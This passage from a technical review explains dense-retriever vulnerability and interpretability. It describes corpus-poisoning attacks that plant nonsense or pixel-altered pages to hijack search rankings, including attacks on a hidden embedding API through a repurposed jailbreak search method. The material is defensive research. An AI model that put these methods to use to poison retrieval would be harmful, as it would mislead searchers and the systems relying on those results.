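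Li and colleagues tested the attack on the retriever SimLM with queries from six collections. It took about two minutes per document, roughly a quarter of the time the fast version of HotFlip needed. HotFlip put more of its texts in the top ten on all six collections, with rates from 44.9% to 77.3%, compared with 32.0% to 50.0% for the new method. Li and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable in effect, which was true at rank 50.

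The new method's advantage is that its text is harder to filter out. Its average perplexity was between 159 and 522, while HotFlip's was above 6,000 on every collection. The text is still nonsense to a person, which Li and colleagues intended because their attacker wants to fill the results with useless pages. They also checked relevance directly, which the researchers who edited real documents did not. GPT-4o mini judged that between 94% and 99% of the new texts did not answer the query.

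### Documents stored as pictures

Some newer retrievers encode a screenshot of each page instead of its text, so developers don't have to extract tables and layouts. This also removes the attacker's main difficulty, because a pixel's brightness is a number that the attacker can change slightly in the direction of the gradient, without needing a shortlist of replacement tokens.

*Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on about 1.2 million screenshots of Wikipedia pages. The researchers used about 30,000 training queries to alter one of the least relevant pages, then added it to the collection. The altered page reached the top ten for 41.9% of unseen queries on DSE, which stores one vector per page, and 26.4% on ColPali, which stores many. They repeated the attack with 100 different pages, and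 the choice of page made almost no difference.

Zhuang and colleagues say that these rates are higher than those of similar attacks on text retrievers. This is true of DPR and ANCE, where one passage reached the top 20 for at most 1% of NQ queries, but not of Contriever, where one passage did so for 84.2%.

In this test, the attacker could change every pixel, which visibly damaged the pages. A less conspicuous attack worked when the attacker targeted ten known queries on one subject. Even when the attacker adjusted only 0.5% to 1% of the pixels at each step, both retrievers ranked the altered page in the top five for all ten queries. Confining the changes to a narrow border around the page worked nearly as well and left the page itself readable.

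The altered pages worked better in some collections than in others. Zhuang and colleagues optimised one page against DSE on Wikipedia, then added it to ten other collections. It reached the top five for 69.2% of queries in one collection, but for 1% or fewer in two others, one of which has French documents and queries.

### A model behind an interface

Keeping a model's weights private may not be enough to protect it, even though most of these texts fail on other models. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) present *TROPT*, a software toolkit that lets researchers apply a search method built for one kind of attack to another. They took a method that others had developed for getting language models to ignore their safety training and successfully used it for corpus poisoning against an embedding model that OpenAI offers only through an online interface.

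The method does not need gradients. It can change tokens and keep the changes that raise the score, which anyone can calculate if they can send texts to an embedding service and get vectors back. The attacker still has to know which model the search system uses. Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that corpus poisoning research has mostly used older and weaker search methods than research on attacking language models, so many published success rates probably understate the worst case.

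## Why are some dense retrievers easier to manipulate than others?

When the GASLITE attack targeted all queries, it worked on almost every query with Contriever and on almost none with all-MPNet. Ben-Tov and Sharif link such differences to whether a longer vector earns a higher score, how crowded the model's embeddings are, and how varied the targeted queries are. They describe these links as correlations and leave the causes to later work.

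### Longer vectors

A retriever that scores by dot product can rank a long vector highly even if it points well away from the query. Suppose the query is at (1, 0), a genuine document at (0.9, 0.1) and a planted text at (2, 3). The planted text has a higher dot product with the query than the genuine document (2 versus 0.9), even though its cosine similarity is lower (0.55 versus 0.99).

Attacks on real retrievers exploit the dot product's sensitivity to vector length. For the query "Hopalong Cassidy's horse's name", the best genuine passage, which says that the horse was called Topper, scored 1.97 on the fine-tuned Contriever. GASLITE's passage, an insult followed by a jumble of words, scored 4.29. The query scored 2.36 when compared with itself, so its vector is about 1.53 long. Since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, the planted passage's vector must be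 at least 2.8 long. E5 uses cosine similarity, so no text can score above 1. For the same query, the planted passage scored 0.98 on E5 and the best genuine one scored 0.91.

Retrievers that rank by dot product are not all easy to attack. In their 2025 rerun of HotFlip, Li and colleagues compared the vector lengths of planted and genuine documents in a collection of arguments. On Contriever, the planted documents' vectors averaged 8.51 and the genuine ones 1.69. On Dragon+, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65, and the attack had little effect. Both models rank by dot product, so their vulnerability depends on how far an attacker can lengthen a vector by choosing odd words. Nobody has yet identified what in a model's design or training determines that limit.

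Ben-Tov and Sharif conclude that dot-product retrievers are more vulnerable than those that use cosine similarity, but their evidence depends heavily on Contriever. When they attacked a topic with one passage, the average success rate was 63% on the four dot-product retrievers and 26% on the five cosine ones. Without the two versions of Contriever, the dot-product average drops to 27%. A closer comparison is between multi-qa-MPNet, which uses the dot product, and all-MPNet, which uses cosine similarity, because both start from the same pretrained model. The attack succeeded on 24.7% of queries for multi-qa-MPNet and 5.0% for all-MPNet. But their developers also fine-tuned them differently, so the similarity measure may not be the reason for the gap.

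There is direct evidence that vector length matters for Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif changed their attack on the fine-tuned version to penalise long vectors. Success dropped sharply once the planted passages' vectors were shorter than about 2, which is near the top of the range for genuine passages.

### How far Contriever overstated the problem

Much of the early evidence came from attacks on Contriever. Ben-Tov and Sharif list four earlier attack studies that used it and warn that it is unrepresentative. Their success rates for getting a document into the top 10 results show that how misleading Contriever is as a guide to other retrievers depends on which queries the attacker targets.

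| Target | Planted passages | Contriever | Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | Average of the other seven retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One known query | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A topic | 10 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 53.6% |
| All queries | 100 | 93.6% | 53.9% | 7.4% |

Attacks on a known query work about as well against other retrievers as against the original Contriever. For attacks on a topic, the success rate against Contriever is about twice the average across retrievers, and for attacks on all queries, it is almost 13 times the average. The early results from Zhong and colleagues came from attacks on all queries, where Contriever is the least typical.

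Besides the length of its vectors, Contriever's training may also make it easier to manipulate. Its developers trained the original version without labelled queries, and Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are easier to fool on queries unlike those they were trained on. One passage filled with copies of sample queries succeeded on 16.4% of topic queries with the original Contriever and on none with the other eight retrievers. Copied queries no longer worked after Contriever was fine-tuned on MS MARCO, but one GASLITE passage still succeeded on 99.2% of topic queries.

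### Crowded embeddings

Some cosine retrievers may be easier to attack than others because of anisotropy, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. Two vectors pointing in random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but with E5, even unrelated texts have a high cosine. Embedding length can't explain the difference between these retrievers, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on it.

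Ben-Tov and Sharif measured how crowded each retriever's embeddings were by averaging the similarity of random pairs of texts, and found that attacks tended to work better where the embeddings were more crowded. The average cosine similarity between a query and an unrelated toxic message, taken from their single-query tests, is a rougher measure of crowding.

| Retriever | Cosine between query and unrelated message | Success on a topic with one passage |
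|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.69 | 42.6% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 17.0% |
| Arctic | 0.17 | 51.4% |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 12.4% |
| all-MPNet | 0.00 | 5.0% |

Arctic does not fit the pattern. It was the easiest of the five models to attack, even though its embeddings of queries and the unrelated messages were much less similar than E5's. Five models are too few to show whether Arctic is an exception or the pattern is weak.

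A simple model shows how crowding could help an attacker. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of a part that all texts share and a part specific to the text. If unrelated texts have an average cosine of $\rho$, then a query and a genuine document have a cosine of $\rho+(1-\rho)s$, where $s$ measures how well their specific parts match. A planted text with only the shared part has a cosine of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with every query. It outranks the genuine document if

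$$\sqrt{\rho}>\rho+(1-\rho)s,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad s<\frac{\sqrt{\rho}}{1+\sqrt{\rho}}$$

For example, in a crowded space with $\rho=0.8$, a genuine document with $s=0.4$ scores 0.88, and the planted text ranks above it with 0.89. With $\rho=0.1$, the genuine document scores 0.46 and the planted text only 0.32.

Crowding also raises the scores of genuine documents, which limits the attacker's advantage. The threshold for $s$ never exceeds 0.5, so a document that matches the query closely still ranks above the attacker's text, however crowded the space is. The model also assumes that the attacker can find a text with no specific part, which may be hard in practice.

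### Hubs

A related idea is hubness. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) defines hubs as items that appear in search results far more often than average, and anti-hubs as items that seldom appear. Hubs also occur without any attack, because some vectors in high-dimensional spaces are close to many more vectors than others are. MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages, so the average passage is in the top ten for about one query in 880,000. A passage that reaches the top ten for even 1% of queries is an extreme hub.

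Artificial hubs can be much stronger than natural ones. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), an attacker altered one image using 100 random captions. The image then ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 other captions, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. Methods for reducing natural hubs did not stop artificial hubs that targeted a single subject.

Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers differ in how easily an attacker can create a hub. This explains little by itself, because any passage that ranks high for many queries is a hub by definition. It would explain more if retrievers with more naturally occurring hubs were also easier to attack, but Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test this.

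### Varied queries

The strongest causal evidence is for the variety of the targeted queries, because an experimenter can change which queries are targeted while keeping the retriever, the collection and the number of passages the same. Ben-Tov and Sharif got a single GASLITE passage into E5's top ten for 42.6% of queries on a topic. When they targeted all queries with one passage, the success rate was about 0% on most retrievers, as expected from the geometry of centroids.

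Differences between collections are harder to interpret. With 100 planted passages aimed at all queries, GASLITE succeeded on 45.4% of NQ queries and 9.5% of MS MARCO queries against E5, and on 41.3% and 12.9% against ANCE. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute the gap to MS MARCO's harder mix of queries. But MS MARCO also has more than three times as many passages, so a planted passage has more to outrank.

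Collection size is probably not the whole explanation. Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison also used HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia articles. Its collection is about twice the size of NQ's, yet with 50 planted passages, five of the eight retrievers were easier to manipulate on HotpotQA than on NQ.

### Retrievers built from large language models

That comparison tested six retrievers built from large language models and two older ones, BGE-M3 and the fine-tuned Contriever. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker with access to each model's weights. They used HotFlip and a set of training queries to write 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens each, aimed at all queries in a collection. They then tested the passages on other queries and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The table gives average success rates at 20 with 50 passages.

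| Retriever | Parameters | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 110 million | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
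| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With 10 passages, the attack succeeded on 49.0% to 94.4% of queries with Contriever and again on none with GTE. GTE was also better at ordinary search, with an average nDCG@10 of 62.8 out of 100 on the BEIR collections, compared with 47.3 for Contriever, so poor search quality does not explain its resistance.

The retrievers built from language models were harder to attack on average, but some were much easier to attack than others. ReasonEmbed and Qwen3-Embedding are both 8-billion-parameter models built on Qwen3, and both use cosine similarity and represent a text by its last token's vector. But the attack succeeded on 10.1% of MS MARCO queries with ReasonEmbed and 0.3% with Qwen3-Embedding. Because the two models share these features, the gap probably comes from the further training each received. ReasonEmbed was trained for queries that require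 reasoning, but so was ReasonIR, which was among the hardest to attack.

Within the Qwen3-Embedding family, larger models seemed harder to manipulate. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version to 11.0% for the 8-billion one, though on NQ the 4-billion version was slightly harder to attack than the 8-billion one. These are only three models, and the lower rates may partly be due to HotFlip searching less effectively on a large model. Across families, size doesn't predict resistance well. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, MiniLM was harder to attack than most of the other retrievers, even though it was smaller than most of them.

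### Correlation with crowding, and an attempt to reduce it

Li and colleagues also tested whether attacks were more successful against retrievers with more crowded embeddings. For each retriever, they averaged the cosine similarity of 100,000 random pairs of documents. They left out Contriever because its results depend so much on vector length, leaving seven retrievers.

The correlation with attack success was strong and statistically significant on MS MARCO ($r=0.91$), but not significant on NQ or HotpotQA. The MS MARCO correlation is based on only seven retrievers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.5 to 0.99. It also mainly reflects the difference between four retrievers on which attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time and the other three.

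IsoScore, a second measure of geometry, is higher when embeddings use their dimensions more evenly. It correlated positively with attack success, at 0.65 on NQ and 0.62 on HotpotQA, whereas the correlation should be negative if crowding makes attacks easier. Neither correlation was significant. The average spectral norm, which measures how much a model's weight matrices can stretch their inputs, had almost no correlation with attack success on either collection.

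Crowding was more consistently linked to a different weakness, sensitivity to changes in the query. Retrievers with more crowded embeddings lost more accuracy when queries contained misspellings, with correlations of 0.92 on NQ, 0.91 on MS MARCO and 0.75 on HotpotQA. To test whether crowding was the cause, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model with a penalty for similar document embeddings. On a collection of financial questions, the average cosine similarity between documents fell from 0.80 to 0.14 and search accuracy stayed the same, but the model did not become consistently better at handling reworded or misspelled queries.

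The result suggests that, in at least one small model, crowding is a sign of this weakness rather than its main cause. The experiment tested only changes to queries, so the question remains open for planted passages. A direct test would be to attack the same model before and after adding the penalty.

Li and colleagues also considered whether GTE's resistance came from its attention. Unlike most retrievers built from language models, GTE lets each token use information from later tokens as well as earlier ones. Converting the smallest Qwen3-Embedding model to work this way and fine-tuning it on MS MARCO did not consistently make it more resistant. That experiment may have used too little training to show an effect, and GTE's developers have not published enough about its training to answer the question.

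### Passages written for another model

The weakness that HotFlip exploits appears to differ between retrievers, because passages written for one rarely worked on another. Li and colleagues planted the 50 passages written for each retriever in the collections searched by the other seven. Every success rate was below 1%, even on Contriever, and even between Qwen3-Embedding and ReasonEmbed, which share a base model.

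GASLITE's passages transferred somewhat better. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that some worked on close relatives of the model they were written for, such as the two versions of Contriever, the two MPNet models, and E5 and Arctic, which was trained starting from E5. Passages aimed at a topic transferred better than those aimed at all queries. Zhong and colleagues had used HotFlip to target all queries and found almost no transfer between the same two versions of Contriever, so both the attack method and the choice of target queries seem to matter.

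In 2025, Li and colleagues suggested that transfer fails because each model represents tokens with different vectors, but they did not test this. The jumbled passages do seem to depend on details of one model's weights. A copied query, however, works on many retrievers because they all give higher scores to text that resembles the query.

Despite the low transfer rates, keeping a retriever's weights secret may not protect it, because an attacker can train a surrogate. In MCARA's attack on coCondenser, a surrogate worked almost as well as the real model's gradients. Li and colleagues did not test surrogates, partly because a poor one would make the target look safer than it is.

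Attacks can also work on models whose internals are hidden behind an online interface. Ben-Tov and Sharif used TROPT to attack one such model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, with ten passages. They also wrote ten for E5, an open model. The passages succeeded on 72% to 76% of 62 test queries. Each rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, but the hidden model was not much safer than the open one.

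### Two very different results for Qwen3

The 2026 comparison found low rates for Qwen3-Embedding, while in GASLITE, Ben-Tov and Sharif reached the top ten results of a Qwen3 embedding model for all 50 known queries they tried. These findings seem to conflict, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | HotFlip, 2026 comparison | GASLITE, known query | GASLITE, topic |
|---|---|---|---|
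| Exact model | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B |
| Target | All queries in a collection | One query, exact wording known | Unseen queries on one subject |
| Planted passages | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| Optimised tokens per passage | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Success means a place in the | Top 20 | Top 10 | Top 10 |
| Success rate | 0.3–11.0% | 100% | 43.0% |

The target probably explains most of the gap, since a plain copy of the known query also reached the top ten every time. Model size explains some of the rest, since HotFlip succeeded more than twice as often on HotpotQA against the 0.6-billion-parameter version as against the 8-billion one. HotFlip's lower rates can't be due to the larger number of passages or the easier top-20 standard, since both should have favoured it.

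A retriever can also seem almost immune to manipulation because the attack used to test it was weak. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE and Zhong and colleagues' version of HotFlip on the retriever GTR-T5. With 100 passages aimed at all MS MARCO queries, HotFlip succeeded on 0% of queries and GASLITE on 3.4%. With one passage aimed at queries about a topic, HotFlip succeeded on 0.2% and GASLITE on 17.0%.

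GTE's 0% needs the same caution. Chance doesn't explain it, because the three collections have 17,837 test queries in total and the result held for all five seeds. But although Li and colleagues describe their white-box tests as an upper bound on how well an attack can work, HotFlip is not the strongest attack available. The result shows that up to 50 short HotFlip passages aimed at all queries do not work on this model, which leaves open how GTE would respond to GASLITE, to an attack on a topic or to a copied query.

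The result also applies only to gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, the model tested. GTE-ModernBERT, which GASLITE misled on more than half of topic queries, has a similar name but a different base model.

The ideal-vector calculation could show why GTE resists manipulation. If vectors at the centres of the query groups also failed to reach the top 20, the arrangement of GTE's embeddings would be protecting it, and a better search for words would help the attacker little. If they did reach the top 20, GTE would be vulnerable to an attacker who found the right words.

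## Why is a dense retriever's relevance decision hard to explain?

BM25 practically explains its own scores, because each score is a sum with one part per query word. Take the invented library page from earlier, in the version that repeats the question without answering it: "The Alder Street library has two reading rooms and a large collection of local maps. Visitors often ask when the Alder Street library closes on Sundays." Someone searches a million documents for "Alder library Sundays", and this page is of average length. With $k_1=1.2$ and natural logarithms, the calculation is:

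| Query word | Documents that contain it | Weight | Times in this page | Multiplier | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 100 | 9.21 | 2 | 1.375 | 12.7 |
| library | 10,000 | 4.61 | 2 | 1.375 | 6.3 |
| Sundays | 20,000 | 3.91 | 1 | 1 | 3.9 |
| Total | | | | | 22.9 |

More than half of the score comes from "Alder", because the word is rare and appears twice. The page still doesn't give the opening hours, so a complete explanation of a score doesn't guarantee that the document is relevant.

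A dense retriever's score is also a sum, $\sum_i q_i d_i$, with 768 parts in DPR and 4,096 in the largest Qwen3-Embedding model. Anyone with the query and document vectors can list the parts and find, for example, that dimension 212 added 0.03. But this doesn't explain the score, because dimension 212 has no label and may not represent anything.

### Why the dimensions need have no meaning

An orthogonal matrix $R$ rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Its defining property is $R^\top R=I$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every vector as it is. If we multiply every query and document vector by the same $R$, then

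$$(Rq)\cdot(Rd)=q^\top R^\top R\,d=q^\top d=q\cdot d$$

Every score and every ranking stays the same. Vector lengths don't change either, so the result also holds for cosine similarity, as *Exploiting Distribution Constraints for Scalable and Efficient Image Retrieval* (2024) shows with the same short proof.

Rotating the query and document vectors together changes how much each dimension contributes to the score, but not the score itself. Suppose the query is at (0.6, 0.8) and the document at (0.8, 0.6). The score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the two dimensions seem to matter equally. If both vectors are rotated so that the query lies at (1, 0), the document moves to (0.96, −0.28) and the score is 0.96 + 0. The first dimension now accounts for the whole score, though the retriever's behaviour is the same.

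The contrastive loss depends only on the scores, so it has the same value for either set of axes. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) makes a similar argument about vectors for single words. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning*, show that a plain dot product allows even more freedom. We can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix $A$ and the documents by $(A^{-1})^\top$ without changing any score, though this may stretch an axis for one and shrink it for the other. Cosine similarity allows only rotations and reflections.

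The embeddings on both sides of a search have to be rotated together to preserve its results. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) reports a test on SigLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Rotating only one of the two sets of embeddings preserved all the distances within each set, but the share of searches with the right item in first place fell by 47.2 percentage points.

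### What the rotation argument leaves open

The proof covers only scores, so a trained model's axes may still be meaningful. Adam, a common training algorithm, scales the update to each weight separately, so training can favour some axes even if the loss doesn't. Meaning can also lie along a direction that combines many dimensions. If documents about law all lie far along some direction $v$, they lie equally far along $Rv$ after the rotation, because $(Rv)\cdot(Rd)=v\cdot d$.

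Zhao and Li found evidence for such directions in CLIP, another model that matches images with text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts concepts from a model's embeddings, on one CLIP model and applied it to another, independently trained one. Its accuracy was 0.28, but rose to 0.92 after they fitted a single rotation between the two models. The models had learned much the same concepts but placed them along different axes. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. If a linear map connects two such models of equal dimension, and their image embeddings are varied enough, the map must be orthogonal.

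Zhao and Li then picked new axes by whitening, which makes the values along different axes uncorrelated across the data without changing the scores. One axis separated animals from flowers and fruit, another picked out vehicles, and another picked out food. Broad categories like these were likely to appear because the image classes spanned animals, vehicles, plants and household objects. Whitening also works poorly when several axes contribute almost equally to the scores, because it can't separate them. Zhao and Li didn't test it on a text retriever.

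### Where the words go

Even with meaningful axes, we would still need to connect the score to the text. For a retriever that averages its token vectors and ranks by dot product, as Contriever does, this looks easy:

$$q\cdot d=q\cdot\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\Bigr)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q\cdot h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the final vector of token $i$ and $n$ is the number of tokens. The score splits exactly into one part per token, much as BM25's splits into one part per query word. But the transformer has already mixed information between the tokens. In the library page, the vector at "closes" carries information from "library" and "Sundays", so the part for "closes" may be large because of the other two words. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) warns that matches between token vectors can be misleading for this reason.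 To measure a word's effect, we have to remove it and encode the page again. If a retriever keeps only the start marker's vector or the last token's, its score can't even be split this way.

Pooling then discards where the information came from. Two tokens at (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same average as two tokens at (0.5, 0.5), so the stored vector can't reveal which pair produced it. The average may also lie far from every sentence in the document. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, prove that for a document of $k$ sentences,

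$$C_{\text{mean}}=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{k-1}{k}\,C_{\text{pair}}}$$

where $C_{\text{pair}}$ is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between two of its sentences, and $C_{\text{mean}}$ is the average distance from a sentence to the pooled vector. With ten sentences, a $C_{\text{pair}}$ of 0.2 gives a $C_{\text{mean}}$ of 0.09, and a $C_{\text{pair}}$ of 0.6 gives 0.32.

The theorem assumes simple averaging of separate sentence vectors. To test whether it roughly holds for a real encoder, Gao and colleagues made 600 texts, each joining ten sentences from scientific papers, and encoded them with BGE-large. The two distances had a rank correlation of 0.88. Some texts were random mixtures that nobody would write, which probably strengthened the correlation. In a varied document, then, no single sentence represents the vector well, and the sentence closest to the document's vector may not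 be the one that matched the query.

### Query and document never meet inside the model

A transformer uses attention to mix information between tokens, and the attention weights show how much each token draws on each of the others. In a reranker, some of these weights connect a query word with a document word, so an investigator can inspect them for clues to the score, though a large weight doesn't prove that the connection decided it. A dense retriever has no such weights because it encodes the document before any query arrives.

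How much each dimension of a document's embedding adds to the score depends on the query's value in that dimension, so the importance of a document word depends on the query as well as the document. Opitz and colleagues conclude that explanations of similarity need to assign importance to pairs of features, one from each text. A ten-word query and a 300-word passage have 3,000 word pairs, more than most people would read.

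Models that keep one vector per token, such as ColBERT, make it easier to see how a query matches a document. ColBERT finds the most similar document token for each query token and adds up the similarities, so its score has one part per query token. Each vector still mixes several pieces of information, but there are more vectors to examine. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed ranking tasks for which single vectors must be exponentially large while sets of vectors can stay fairly small.

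### When a document is missing from the results

Someone may also want to know why a relevant document did not appear. A single vector per text adds a possible reason that has nothing to do with the wording. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that if some query must be able to return every possible set of $k$ documents out of $n$, the number of dimensions $D$ has to satisfy

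$$D\ge\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where all vectors have length 1 and each document in the set must outscore every other document by at least $2\gamma$. For sets of 100 from a million documents and a gap of 0.2, that is at least 425 dimensions. With too few dimensions, some sets are out of reach however the query is worded.

Real users need only a tiny fraction of those sets, so the bound rarely identifies the cause of a particular failure. Weller and colleagues built a test called LIMIT, with queries such as "who likes apples?" and short lists of what each person likes. Its small version has 46 documents, and 12 dimensions are enough to rank them correctly for every query if an optimiser places the vectors freely. The best embedding model they tried had far more dimensions but ranked less than 60% of the relevant documents in its top two. A language model that read all the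 queries and documents together got every query right.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) located such failures by keeping the stored document vectors fixed and calculating, for each query, a vector that ranked its relevant documents as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these ideal query vectors retrieved at least 95% of the relevant documents, while the real query encoders rarely retrieved more than 50%. A search engine couldn't run this calculation for a new query, because it requires knowing which documents are relevant. But it shows that the document vectors usually allowed a good ranking and that the query's vector was in the wrong place. An explanation that only highlights words in the missing document would not reveal this problem with the query vector.

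### Effects that don't add up

Suppose a query has the vector (1, 0) and a document has three sentences, two that match the query perfectly, at (1, 0), and one that is unrelated, at (0, 1). With average pooling and no mixing between sentences, the cosine similarity between the query and the document is 0.89. Removing one matching sentence lowers it to 0.71, a loss of 0.19. Removing both lowers it to 0, a loss of 0.89, which is more than twice the two separate losses combined. Each matching sentence looks fairly unimportant when removed alone because the other still matches the query.

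There is no obviously right way to divide the 0.89, and Shapley values, a method from game theory, are only one rule for doing it. BM25 has a milder form of this problem, because its score splits exactly between query words but not between repetitions of a word. If we ignore the change in length, deleting one "Alder" from the library page lowers its score by about 3.5 points, and deleting both lowers it by 12.7. We can see this interaction directly in BM25's formula, whereas a transformer's interactions depend on the whole text.

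A document's rank also depends on its competitors. Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Information Retrieval*, illustrate their survey with a ranking for "can you do yoga from a chair". The top result, a list of chair poses, scores 9.37, and a buying guide for yoga ball chairs in fourth place scores 9.31. Whatever accounts for most of the 9.37 probably accounts for most of the 9.31 as well. The order depends on the small remainder:

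$$s(q,d_1)-s(q,d_2)=q\cdot(d_1-d_2)$$

When two pages' scores for a query are compared, anything their vectors have in common cancels out. "Both pages mention yoga and chairs" may explain either page's score well, but it doesn't explain why one page ranks above the other. A page can also drop in the ranking while its score stays the same, because somebody has added a better match or planted a passage that outscores it.

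### Different questions, different explanations

Anand and colleagues distinguish explanations of one document's score, of a preference between two documents and of a whole ranked list. They also separate local explanations, which concern one query, from global ones, which concern the model's behaviour across queries. Suppose a retriever ranks the library page that repeats the question above the page that says "On Sundays it is open from ten until four." Four questions about this ranking have different answers, all invented here:

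| Question | Possible answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the first page get this score? | Most of it depends on the sentence about Sundays. | Whether the other page gains as much from its own sentence |
| Why is it above the other page? | It repeats the library's name, where the other page has "it". | Whether the name alone would reverse the order |
| What edit would change the order? | Replacing "it" with the library's name puts the other page first. | Whether a different edit would also work |
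| What does the model do in general? | It tends to favour pages that repeat a name. | Whether that tendency decided this case |

Researchers can answer the last question with controlled pairs like those Fayyaz and colleagues used to study surface features. They can answer the third with adversarial modifications, and Anand and colleagues count adversarial examples among the methods of explanation. A successful attack identifies one change that is enough to raise a document's rank, but it doesn't show that the same feature determined the ranking of ordinary documents. GASLITE's jumbled tokens, for instance, reveal a weakness in the model but hardly ever occur in real pages.

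### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing a reader finds the explanation. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa.

Suppose a tool highlights "open from ten until four" as the reason for the second library page's score. A searcher would probably accept this, since those words answer the question. Yet deleting them lowers the score only from 0.80 to 0.79, while deleting the library's name instead lowers it to 0.55. The highlighted words are why a person would choose the page, but they have little effect on the retriever's score. Conversely, a faithful explanation of a planted passage's score could highlight a string of nonsense, and readers might think the tool was broken.

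Choosing explanations for their plausibility is therefore especially risky with dense retrievers. People expect the answer to matter most, but in tests by Fayyaz and colleagues, surface features often had a larger effect. A tool that always highlights the answer would please its users and hide this weakness. Anand and colleagues report that a surprising number of papers in the field support their claims of interpretability with only anecdotal experiments, typically by showing people a few explanations and asking whether they are good, which measures plausibility.

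A fidelity test instead uses the explanation to make a second prediction and compares it with the model's. The investigator can keep only the highlighted words, fit a simpler model that imitates the ranking, or write a counterfactual document. But deleting words can leave a broken sentence, and the score may drop because the sentence is broken rather than because the deleted words mattered. A simpler model can also reproduce a ranking for the wrong reasons. For example, if the pages with the answer also repeat the name most, counting names will produce the retriever's order even if the retriever relied on the answer. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern in *IMRNNs* about explanations based on a simpler stand-in model.

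Opitz and colleagues conclude that no existing explanation method is guaranteed to be faithful, and they recommend treating each explanation as a separate piece of evidence. In their example, several kinds of study, including attribution and tests with documents that differ only by a negation, suggest that similarity models give too little weight to words like "not". Agreement between methods is stronger evidence than one convincing heat map, provided that the methods don't share a flaw.

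### A difficulty of degree

Saxena and colleagues call dense retrievers black boxes, in contrast to BM25, which matches terms transparently. When a retriever's weights are public, anyone can inspect every intermediate number, but we still lack a short description of those numbers that is both understandable and correct. Anand and colleagues note that even among ranking models presented as interpretable by design, most are only partly interpretable.

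Researchers can partly describe what an embedding represents. Probes can test whether it contains information about a topic, though the relevance score may not use that information. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to represent each of a retriever's embeddings as a few active features, which a language model then described. People given these descriptions could usually predict which of two passages the retriever would rank higher. A fluent description can still be wrong, so *Xetrieval* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared its descriptions with descriptions of an untrained autoencoder's features. It also altered the document embeddings along the chosen features to see whether the scores changed.

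Park and colleagues built a second retriever whose score has the same form as BM25's, with one part for each feature that the query and the passage share. Its scores can be split into these parts exactly, like the library page's score. But the split describes the original dense retriever only as far as the two retrievers compute the same thing, and search quality dropped when they replaced the original embeddings with versions rebuilt from the features.

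## How much do the available explanation methods reveal?

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the parts it names and see whether the score changes as predicted. Researchers have tested few of the available methods this way on retrievers. More often they check something easier, such as whether the parts of an explanation add up to the score or whether people can understand its labels.

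### Dividing a score among words

In a transformer, a word's final vector mixes contributions from the whole text. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, keep the contributions separate on their way through the model. They write the vector of token $i$ in layer $\ell$ as a sum with one part for each of the $N$ input tokens:

$$x_i^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_{i\leftarrow k}^{\ell}$$

Each part then passes through the next layer separately. This is easy for attention, because once the model has computed its attention weights, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The feed-forward layers are harder because they contain a nonlinear activation function. DecompX replaces this function with a straight line through the origin and the point given by the function's actual input and output, so the parts still add up to the model's real output.

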